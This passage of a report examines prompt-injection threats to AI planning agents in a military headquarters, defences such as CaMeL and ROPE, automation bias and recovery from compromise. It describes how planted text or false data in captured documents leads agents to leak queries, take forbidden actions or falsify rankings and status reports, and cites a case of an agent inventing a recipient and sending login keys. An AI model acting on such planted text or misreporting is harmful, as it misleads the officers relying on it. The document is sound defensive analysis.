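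The agent has to call a tool to change a track or send a message, and software can inspect and block that call. Leaks are harder to catch because even a request to read something gives information away. If the agent asks a civilian weather service for the river level at the ford's exact coordinates, anyone who has compromised that service learns where the brigade is looking. The agent can deliver a distorted recommendation without making any unusual call, because it normally shows rankings to officers.

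### Training the model and filtering its input

Most of the evidence on defences comes from simulated office work. *AgentDojo* (2024) has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, covering banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. It evaluates an attack by the agent's tool calls and the resulting state of the simulated environment, according to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder set of 60 tasks. The agent has to change its plan as it works, and some of the instructions it finds in outside material are helpful and need to be followed. Neither set includes military planning.

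One defence is to train the model to follow the user's instructions and not those planted in data. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained this way, planted instructions succeeded in 1.9% of AgentDojo cases but 9.0% of AgentDyn cases. The AgentDyn figure for ordinary Llama was 11.9%. Meta SecAlign completed 55% of the AgentDyn tasks, compared with 10% for ordinary Llama, so Li and colleagues consider this kind of training more practical than most alternatives.

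A 9% failure rate is still high when an enemy can try repeatedly. If the enemy plants ten documents and each has an independent 9% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%.

Some newer models resist the standard attack much better. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. But Li and colleagues suspect that many newer models have seen that attack in training. A low success rate may therefore mean that a model recognises a familiar text, and attackers who adapt their text can succeed more often.

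A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that screens documents before the agent reads them. On AgentDyn, a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 38% to under 2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 10%. PIGuard could not reliably distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Another filter, PromptGuard2, didn't reduce task completion when there was no attack, but it let 27% of attacks through. When it detected an attack, it discarded the whole document, including the parts the agent needed, so the agent completed only 21% of its tasks under attack.

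Filters could do even worse in a headquarters. Captured orders consist largely of instructions, so a strict filter might discard most of them. An enemy who can add a paragraph to a genuine report could also use the filter to keep that report from the agent. In the AutoDojo tests, filters gave the least protection when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document required.

### Designing for a deceived model

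Training and filtering both try to prevent deception. The alternative is to assume that deception will sometimes succeed and limit what a deceived model can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action.

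They describe six designs that move towards this goal by giving up some of the agent's freedom:

| Design | Restriction | What planted text in a document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model, which never reads the document |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned message |
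| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer for that document |
| Dual model | A planner directs the work without seeing outside text, and a reader without tools handles that text | Falsify the values that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program before any outside text arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses |
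| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Distort the answer, since only the request is deleted |

The researchers illustrate the second design with an assistant that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant decides in advance to read the calendar and then email the boss. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third step, but can rewrite the body of the email. This may embarrass an office, but a rewritten summary of the enemy's positions would be more serious for a brigade commander.

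Map-reduce may be the most useful of the simpler designs for intelligence work. If the brigade has 30 captured documents, 30 separate readers can each answer whether their document places the enemy at the ford. A planted document can then change only its own reader's answer, not the other 29.

### Separating the planner from the reader

The British programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. One model, the planner, receives the captain's request and the list of tools, but never a captured document. The other, the reader, receives the document but has no tools. An ordinary program called the orchestrator stores whatever the reader returns under a name, such as "value 1". The planner can direct the orchestrator to put value 1 into the comparison of crossings without receiving its contents, so text inside value 1 can't change the plan.

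A planner that can't see the data it works with may also make mistakes that a normal agent would not. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to send login keys to a colleague whose address was in the inbox. The defence being tested hid all the addresses from the planner, which invented a plausible one and sent the keys there, even though there had been no attack. A military planning agent that can't read grid references might similarly invent one.

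### Labels and fixed rules

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, extends the dual-model design. In their system, CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a short program. A special interpreter runs the program line by line and labels every value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed rules.

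The labels have to follow the data through every calculation, otherwise an attacker could get rid of them by having the agent summarise a document. If the program computes a value z from x and y, the usual rules are

trust(z) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

When an agent combines inputs, the result is only as trustworthy as the least trusted input, and only people allowed to see all the inputs may see it. Suppose a radar track is trusted and the brigade may share it with an ally, while a captured order is untrusted and restricted to brigade staff. Anything the agent computes from both is untrusted and restricted to brigade staff.

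The brigade could then set rules such as these:

- No untrusted value may enter a command that merges or deletes a track.
- A message may go only to people who may read everything in it.
- An untrusted ranking may appear on a staff officer's screen.

Ordinary code applies the rules, so there is no model at that step for planted text to mislead. But the protection depends on the quality of the code's checks. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested 33 attack variants against four sets of checks. A simple list of permitted tools would have let 27 through, basic checks on the details of each call 18, and more careful checks 6. The strictest set, which tied each permission to the current task, would have let through one.

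Labels can also block much legitimate work. *SPA* (2026) reports on a system that already separated planning from outside data. Without labels, attacks succeeded in only 4 of 949 runs. Adding labels stopped those four but cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, largely because the rules barred the agent from using outside data in sensitive calls. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes more permissive schemes that let an agent work freely with untrusted data and block only certain dangerous destinations. For the brigade, those destinations would include the track database and any link out of the headquarters.

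A headquarters can avoid many of these rules by making the agent read-only. An agent with no tool for merging tracks can't merge them, however thoroughly the enemy deceives it, but somebody then has to merge duplicates by hand. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks through queries, and its protection can disappear if other agents act on the output. If a logistics agent moves fuel whenever the planning agent ranks a crossing first, the planning agent can in effect move fuel. Every agent that uses the recommendation therefore needs to receive its labels too.

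### One request through the system

Suppose the captain asks for a ranking of the bridge and the ford, based on current tracks and all documents captured since yesterday. In a CaMeL-style system, her request could go like this:

1. The planner receives the request and the list of tools. It has not seen the captured order.
2. The planner writes a program that fetches the tracks and documents, has the reader extract facts from each document, compares the crossings and shows the captain the result.
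3. The interpreter fetches the tracks and labels them as data from the brigade's own sensors. It fetches the captured order and labels it untrusted, for brigade staff only.
4. The reader goes through the order and fills in a form with three fields: unit, place and time of departure. The planted paragraph leads it to enter that the enemy company left the ford yesterday.
5. The interpreter checks that the form contains a unit, a place and a time, and stores it with the order's labels. If the planted paragraph also called for a track merge, nothing happens, because the reader has no tools and the program has no such step.
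6. A second model without tools compares the crossings, using the tracks and the form. It ranks the ford first. The interpreter labels the ranking untrusted because one of its inputs was.
7. The interpreter checks the rules for displaying a ranking. The captain belongs to the brigade's staff, and untrusted rankings may appear on her screen, so the check passes.

The system has worked as designed. No track has changed and no data has left the headquarters, but the captain's screen still lists the wrong crossing first.

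### CaMeL's results and the best of 2026

According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This means planted text can't cause an action that the rules forbid, provided the rules and the interpreter are correct. That protection seems worth a loss of seven percentage points, but other tests found larger losses.

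| Test | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, as Aljumaily and colleagues report it | 84% | 77% |
| AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 30% |
| AgentDyn with GPT-4o | 53% | 0% |

The second row comes from *AgentSys* (2026), which attributes the loss of usefulness to CaMeL's rigid execution. A small model such as GPT-4o-mini may also struggle to write a correct program in advance. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in the tests behind the second and third rows. The AutoDojo comparison of ten defences found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models tested.

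CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn because it writes its program before it reads anything, and every AgentDyn task requires the agent to change its plan after reading something. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do so. Military planning probably resembles AgentDyn more than AgentDojo, since a new report can change which questions the staff need to ask. A brigade could still use a fixed program for routine comparisons, such as ranking two known crossings.

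ROPE achieved the best result of 2026 on such open-ended tasks. It lets the agent change its plan freely and checks only the calls that alter something or send data out. Before such a call, fixed code checks the sensitive details, such as the recipient of a message. Each detail must normally appear word for word in the user's request, in a message from an authenticated sender the user named, or in the user's protected records. A language model decides which of these sources count for the task, but it reads only trusted input.

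Across four models on AgentDyn, attacks succeeded against ROPE 0.2–0.3% of the time, and agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defense. With GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks fell from 49.6% to 0.3%, while completed tasks fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. ROPE can also handle a request to follow instructions in a colleague's email, because it checks the sender. In the brigade, the agent could follow a signed order from the division without giving a captured document the same authority.

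These figures need an independent check, because several of ROPE's developers also helped create AgentDyn. The models were also well behind the best available in 2026. ROPE assumes attackers can't forge a sender's identity, so a stolen account would defeat part of it. The word-for-word check also rejects correct values that the agent has calculated. If the agent worked out a meeting point halfway between two units, ROPE could stop the agent from sending the coordinates because they appear in no trusted text.

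Attackers may also switch from planting instructions to planting false data. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of tests against leading defences, while false data that the agent mistook for trusted data succeeded in up to 50%.

### Blocking an action and correcting advice

Both crossings appear in the captain's request, so a check like ROPE's would accept either as the agent's answer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still steer an agent's choice among accepted values. They also exclude attacks that only mislead the user through the agent's reply. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) excludes attacks that distort a summary, because they involve no tool call to intercept, and *AttriGuard* (2026) puts such attacks in a separate class. This makes sense for an office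 assistant, whose worst mistakes are usually payments, deletions and leaks. But these defences leave out the main risk of a decision-support system, which exists to produce text for someone to act on.

Even when the rules work, a deceived agent can misuse the permissions it has, as experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues show. They gave two small open models 13 tasks and attacked each model 156 times with the strictest checks in place. The smaller model tried to do what the attacker wanted in 64% of the attacks and the larger in 84%, but the checks let only 1.3% and 7.7% succeed. All the successes came from one task, in which the attacker made the agent falsely describe a pressure reading as normal in a status report it had permission to write. If the attacks were spread evenly, each model faced 12 per task, and 7.7% of 156 is also 12, so the false report seems to have got past the checks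 every time with the larger model.

Their scale of harm rates writing a file at 3 out of 10, whatever the file contains, although they note that an operator may rate false content higher. A brigade would have to do so, because a false report about the ford could do more harm than most of the actions at the top of the scale, which include changing a system's configuration.

Restricting the reader's answers further doesn't solve the problem. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) mentions a branch of information-flow research that measures how much information gets through a barrier, and the same measure can apply to an enemy's influence. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is far too little to contain an instruction to merge tracks but enough to decide between a bridge and a ford. Choosing one of the planning agent's three courses of action takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

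Falsified answers can also change what a fixed program does next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the separation of planner and reader to agents that operate a computer. It found that false readings could make the agent take the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. The brigade's program might send a drone to the ford only if a captured document places the enemy there. The enemy could keep the drone away by making the reader answer "no", without breaking any rule.

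The enemy may not need a hidden instruction, because an ordinary sentence saying that the company has left the ford could lead the reader to fill in the same form. A filter would find nothing suspicious, and a model trained to ignore planted instructions would correctly treat the sentence as data. An experienced intelligence officer might believe it too. Designers can block an action just by deciding in advance what the agent may do, but correcting the advice requires someone who knows whether the company is still at the ford.

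Labels can at least show the captain that the ranking depends on a captured document. Braga and colleagues want every recommendation in their Brazilian design to include a justification that an officer can trace to its sources. This helps if she has time to check the document, ideally against a source the enemy doesn't control. But most rankings will draw on some outside document, so if they were all labelled "untrusted", the label would soon mean little to her.

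A more informative warning would show whether the untrusted material changed the answer. The system could run the comparison again without the captured documents. If the bridge then comes first, the captain knows that the recommendation for the ford depends on those documents. To find which document matters, the system could remove one at a time, which takes 30 more runs for 30 documents. An enemy can defeat this by planting two documents with the same story, because removing either one leaves the other. Testing every pair would take another 435 runs.

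This comparison doesn't show which answer is right, since the captured order might be true and the brigade's older reports wrong. It also requires the model to give stable answers, because otherwise the ranking might change by chance. Braga and colleagues propose scoring a future prototype's recommendations against courses of action chosen by experts. Running that test with and without planted documents would measure how far an enemy can shift the advice, even when the agent never makes a forbidden call.

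## Human approval and misplaced trust

An officer must approve the planning agent's ranking before anyone moves, so her approval is the last security control before several hundred vehicles set off for the ford. Like any control, it stops only some attacks.

### What an approver can catch

The officer can catch a recommendation that conflicts with something she already knows. If the agent proposes artillery fire on a farm where the brigade's medics set up this morning, she will probably stop it. She can also catch an order that doesn't fit the commander's intent. For example, the agent may suggest waiting two days for better weather because it has no record of the commander saying at the evening briefing that the division's attack depends on crossing by dawn.

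An officer who approves an AI's recommendation can't catch a plausible falsehood in the data behind it if she has no other way to check that data. For example, enemy companies do leave fords, so a false report that a company left a ford yesterday would fit everything she knows. An enemy who understands this will avoid absurd lies and feed the system plausible ones.

A US missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how such a falsehood can get past many people, even without an attacker. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the details come from officials who spoke to reporters. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the target database still listed it as military. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool with no link to that database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to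 pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the record.

The Minab school strike killed 123 children, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag dated intelligence. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system chose the target by itself.

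An enemy who altered one database record could produce the same kind of mistake. But satellite pictures had shown a playground and separate entrances years before the strike, so an approver with a recent picture and time to look at it could have caught the error.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

Patriot is a US air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. It can recommend a launch to its crew or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and worsened because of an established habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

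The first accident killed the two crew of a British Tornado jet. According to a 2004 accident summary from Britain's Ministry of Defence, cited by Horowitz and Kahn, the Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the jet did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal. The soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They lacked the communications equipment that would have shown them more of the airspace, and their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system. The ministry concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

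Ten days later, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer responded to a false missile track by ordering launchers made ready, and one fired because it was in automatic mode. The officer apparently had not meant the order as permission to launch.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nominally a human check on the software, but it had no information that the software lacked. The number of flights also increased the danger. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, later pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties with some 60 Patriot units deployed. With that many flights and units, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody.

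### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. After answering, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice.

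People with the least background in AI switched to the AI's answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the rates include switches to correct advice, so they measure how often people relied on the AI, not how often they were wrong to do so. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

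*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjustment for differences such as trust in AI, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the others 18.2% when the picture showed enough to prove the AI wrong. This is encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers looking at drawings in a survey, and the researchers could not establish that training caused the gap.

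Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is doubtful. They say it covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the cadets completed 1,180 of the easier trials, and if AI advice came in 44% of them, as it did overall, about 519 included advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly every trial with AI advice. Many of the "rejections" may be cases where cadets kept an answer that the AI had just confirmed. For the same reason, wrong advice probably overturned a cadet's correct answer more than 8.3% of the time.

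Wrong AI advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. A patient attacker would use a compromised command system similarly, leaving its advice unaltered for weeks before changing the one recommendation that matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people follow wrong advice more often when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

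The effect was far smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI help, they abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake by following the AI's advice 29 times. Time pressure didn't change how often they switched to a wrong answer, but it made the resulting errors larger.

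The studies probably disagree partly because their participants differ. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did a realistic version of their own work, perhaps because online volunteers have little reason to check the AI's answers. People also defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is a problem for the brigade, because the captain can't look at the ford the way a radiologist can look again at a mammogram.

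Language models may add to the problem because they write so well. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work in which people given fluent AI help felt a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. There is less evidence on whether people catch a language model's errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which doctors used GPT-4. In one, it did not significantly improve diagnosis. In the other, doctors using it scored better on patient care but took longer. Those trials measured how much ordinary advice helped, so they provide little evidence on whether people would notice planted falsehoods.

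### How many corrupted recommendations get through

Suppose a headquarters receives 200 recommendations a day, an attacker has corrupted 1% of them, and the reviewer catches 60% of the corrupted ones. The average number that pass each day is

200 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.8.

If all corruptions and catches are independent of one another, at least one corruption gets through on about 55% of days. All three inputs are invented, but the calculation shows how quickly the result changes with the reviewer's workload.

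A reviewer who works ten hours has three minutes for each of 200 recommendations. Assume that every three minutes of checking finds 60% of the corruption still undetected, and that the reviewer always divides the ten hours equally:

| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Corrupted ones caught | Corrupted ones that pass each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 minutes | 84% | 0.2 |
| 200 | 3 minutes | 60% | 0.8 |
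| 400 | 90 seconds | 37% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 17% | 8.3 |

When the number of recommendations rises fivefold, the reviewer lets through about ten times as many corrupted ones, because more arrive and the reviewer catches a smaller share. Rushing the review does similar harm even when the volume stays the same. If the staff must finish all 200 recommendations in five hours, they have 90 seconds for each, and 1.3 corrupted recommendations pass instead of 0.8.

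A reviewer's average catch rate can overstate the protection against an enemy who chooses which corruptions to plant. A reviewer might catch 95% of implausible corruptions and 25% of plausible ones, which averages 60% if the two are equally common. If the enemy plants two corruptions a day, an average of 0.8 would get through at that rate. If the enemy plants only plausible ones, 1.5 would get through, nearly twice as many, without any more data being corrupted.

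### Making staff distrust a sound system

An attacker can also try to make the staff stop using a system that works. Suppose the planning software is right 95% of the time and staff working by hand are right 80% of the time. With 200 decisions a day, the staff would make 10 errors with the software and 40 without it. An attacker who persuades the headquarters to abandon the software therefore causes 30 extra errors a day, compared with 0.8 from corrupted recommendations that the reviewer approves. A corrupted recommendation can still be worse than an ordinary error, because the attacker chooses what mistake the staff will make.

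An attack meant to make people distrust the system needs only a few errors that everybody notices. The enemy might make the system report a tank in a lake, or publish a screenshot of a recommendation to shell a hospital. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after seeing it fail. False alarms often cause people to stop using automation, according to *Trusting the Tool*. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* warns that soldiers bypass systems they don't trust.

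Rejecting a system's correct output can be deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of a crew overriding a correct machine. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but the crew, under extreme stress, came to believe that a fighter was descending towards them.

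The best protection is to know the system's normal error rate before an attack. Staff who expect about ten errors a day will see that three embarrassing ones prove little. They can then check whether the three share a source and set aside only the recommendations that used it. This is much harder if headquarters has told its soldiers that the system doesn't make mistakes.

### Measures that might help

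Explanations have a mixed record of preventing over-reliance on AI recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which they increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the answer was much easier than solving the problem alone. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. A list of the sources behind a recommendation differs from an explanation of the model's reasoning. It may work better if it shows whether the sources are independent, because an officer can act on knowing that four reports all came from one captured document.

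A statement of uncertainty takes only seconds to read, and the cadets responded to one. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. However, the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label did not indicate whether the advice was correct. An attacker who can make a compromised system sound certain could exploit the same response.

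Some designs ask for a person's own judgement before showing the machine's. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that this reduces over-reliance. It doesn't prevent it entirely, because participants in both aircraft experiments answered first and some still dropped correct answers. In a 2026 trial described in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the AI's opinion than with conventional resources, whether they saw it before or after giving their own. The order may therefore matter less for ordinary accuracy than for resisting bad advice.

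None of these experiments used a second human reviewer, so the case for one rests mostly on calculation. If two reviewers each catch 60% of corrupted recommendations independently, together they miss 16%, and 0.32 pass each day instead of 0.8. But if both reviewers catch 95% of implausible corruptions and 25% of plausible ones, the number falls only to 0.57. A second reviewer, like a second AI model, is most useful with different information from the first, such as the raw drone video.

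A delay before an irreversible action gives new evidence time to arrive, as the British finding on the Tornado suggests. Looking at the same screen for longer may help less, since time pressure didn't change how often the tumour experts gave in to the AI.

The West Point results give training the most encouraging military evidence, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short introduction could increase people's trust without making them more careful. Few users may get even that introduction. Stanley told Congress that the department's GenAI.mil platform had over 1.2 million users and that more than 30,000 people, or about 2.5%, had received training. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) warns that many untrained users let a model replace critical thinking.

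The table uses assumed times for a headquarters with 200 recommendations a day, five of them irreversible.

| Measure | Added time per day | Could it expose the false report about the ford? |
|---|---|---|
| Show sources and their independence | 3.3 hours, at one minute each | Yes, if one source is behind the whole ranking |
| State uncertainty | 17 minutes, at five seconds each | Only if the system has reason to doubt the report |
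| Ask for a human judgement first | 33 hours, at ten minutes each | Unlikely if the officer reads the same report |
| Add a second reviewer | 10 hours, at three minutes each | Only if the reviewer has other information |
| Delay irreversible actions | 50 minutes of waiting, at ten minutes each | Yes, if a drone or scout can look in that time |
| Train staff | None during the battle | Perhaps, if they learn to ask where a report came from |

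Asking for a human judgement on all 200 would occupy more than three officers for ten hours each, so a headquarters could spare the staff only for the most important decisions. Showing sources and delaying irreversible actions seem to offer the most benefit for the effort, because they can reveal information the approver didn't already have.

Commanders' incentives can undermine human approval as a safeguard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard argues that if the army punishes a commander who ignores the AI and then loses, other commanders will learn to follow the AI blindly.

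### Can approval keep up with combat?

US officials say that people remain in control. The Department of War announced Agent Network, whose agents turn intelligence into options within seconds, with a promise that commanders stay "in charge of every decision". Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI makes no lethal ones (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). Annett and Giordano support part of this view in *Losing the Loop*, where they describe human judgement as active, visible and attributable when AI only analyses and recommends.

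Fast software could improve human approval by leaving more time to check recommendations. If agents do in seconds what took a staff four hours, the staff could spend one of those hours checking the result and still finish three hours earlier. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Defense One, 2026), Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication on AI agents, says he has seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon.

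Critics doubt that forces will spend the saved time on checking. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the Pentagon's approach was like sprinting with scissors. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not amount to control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

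War on the Rocks reports that the Iran campaign involved about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. It also cites a claim from Project Maven that the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day. One person approving 5,000 targets one at a time over 24 hours would have about 17 seconds for each.

A theatre command can divide target checks among many reviewers. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which 50 reviewers could do in one ten-hour shift each. For 5,000 targets, the command would need 250 reviewers. Those numbers are large but possible, so whether approval keeps up depends heavily on how many people a force assigns to it. The officials who described the Minab inquiry to Bloomberg said cuts to civilian-protection staff had contributed to the strike.

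Official statements on Agent Network give the time in which agents produce options, but not how long a commander will have to examine them or how many each commander will receive. MeriTalk reports that the department wants to keep people in "supervisory roles", but supervising a stream of decisions is a different job from making each one. Trial results would help settle these questions, but War on the Rocks found that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. An intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One that governing all the agents now spreading through the department will be nearly impossible.

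How much human approval adds also depends on how much time the decision allows. A Patriot crew with a minute to act can add little unless it has information that the software lacks, so its commanders have to exercise most of their control beforehand, by deciding where and when the system may fire automatically. The brigade has until dawn, so if a second drone can reach the ford in half an hour, time pressure doesn't force the captain to approve the crossing based on one captured document.

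## Containing a compromise and operating without the AI

Suppose the captain approves the ford, and at 03:00, with the first vehicles already moving, monitoring software raises an alarm. The application that summarises captured documents has started to query the track database for the first time. An intruder took control of the application at 20:00, but nobody in the headquarters knows that yet. The staff must decide what to disconnect and which of the night's recommendations are still valid, while continuing to command the brigade.

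Cyber resiliency is a system's ability to get through a compromise. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), published as NIST Special Publication 800-160 Volume 2, assumes that an adversary will get past the defences and stay inside for a long time. It sets four goals for a system in that position: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt.

### The four goals in a brigade headquarters

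Before any attack, the brigade decides which tasks must continue whatever happens, such as tracking its own battalions and issuing orders. It also decides who may disconnect an application at night without first asking the colonel.

Withstanding an attack means keeping those essential tasks going while it lasts. Ross and colleagues point out that this is possible without detecting the attack. For example, the brigade could replace the document application with a clean copy every six hours, whether or not anything looks wrong. An intruder who got in at a random moment would then keep control for three hours on average, provided they couldn't get back in the same way.

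Recovery means restoring the lost functions, and the difficulty is knowing how far to trust them afterward. The handbook warns that an intruder may exploit the confusion of a recovery to gain a new foothold. For example, an intruder could offer help over the radio and persuade a tired captain to give out an administrator's password.

Adapting means changing how the brigade works as threats and technology change. For example, the brigade might decide that no agent may recommend an irreversible move based only on captured documents.

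The handbook lists 14 techniques that serve these goals, including segmentation, redundancy, diversity and deception, and notes that some of them conflict. For example, two identical planning agents have the same flaws, so using two different ones makes it harder to attack both at once, but they are harder to maintain and the staff have twice as much to learn.

### From the alarm to a clean restart

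The alarm at 03:00 came from software that compares each application's current and past behaviour. This method can detect an attack that nobody has seen before. It would have missed an intruder who only wrote false summaries, because the application normally writes summaries.

The staff next isolate the application by closing its few permitted routes to the rest of the network. They also cancel its credentials, because a copied key would still work from another machine. They leave the application running, since switching it off could erase evidence held in memory. With this one application isolated, the brigade loses its document summaries. If the suspect component were the common data layer, isolating it would cut off every application that reads from it.

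The staff then find out which recommendations relied on the application and withdraw them. A withdrawn recommendation should disappear from every screen, and notice of the withdrawal has to reach anyone who has already acted on it, by voice radio or messenger if the data links are down. The lead battalion can still stop short of the ford, but artillery fire can't be undone. The staff also need to delete any notes that agents made from the false summaries, or the planning agent may use the same false information the following night.

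To restore the application, the staff install a version they know is good. If the intruder arrived at 20:00 and the newest backup was made at midnight, that backup is a bad choice. A version from 18:00 is clean, but it still has the flaw that let the intruder in, so someone has to fix or block that flaw first. If the model was poisoned, every earlier copy may be poisoned too, and no brigade can retrain a model overnight.

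The restored application should return to service with read-only access. An officer can give it documents she has already read and compare its summaries with her own. If its summaries are accurate, it gets its other permissions back one at a time. Even many accurate summaries don't prove that the intruder is gone, because a patient intruder would leave the test documents alone.

### Tracing what each recommendation used

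Suppose the brigade's agents made 60 recommendations between 20:00 and 03:00. Nine were based on a summary from the compromised application. Five more, including a fuel plan that assumed a crossing at the ford, were based on one of those nine. The staff therefore need to withdraw 14 recommendations and can keep the other 46.

If rechecking a recommendation by hand takes ten minutes, two captains can work through the 14 in 70 minutes and finish at 04:10. Without records, they wouldn't know which 14 of the 60 to recheck. Rechecking all 60 would take until 08:00, well after the crossing was due, so they would have to throw out the whole night's work or gamble that most of it was sound.

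Each recommendation needs its own record of every item the agent read, the version of each item, the version of the model, and any earlier recommendations it built on. Access logs alone aren't enough, because they may show that the planning agent fetched a summary at 01:15 but not which of the eight or nine recommendations it made that hour used it. With these per-recommendation records, software can mark everything that used the compromised application, then everything that used those items, repeating until it finds nothing new. The records have to be stored where the compromised application can't alter them.

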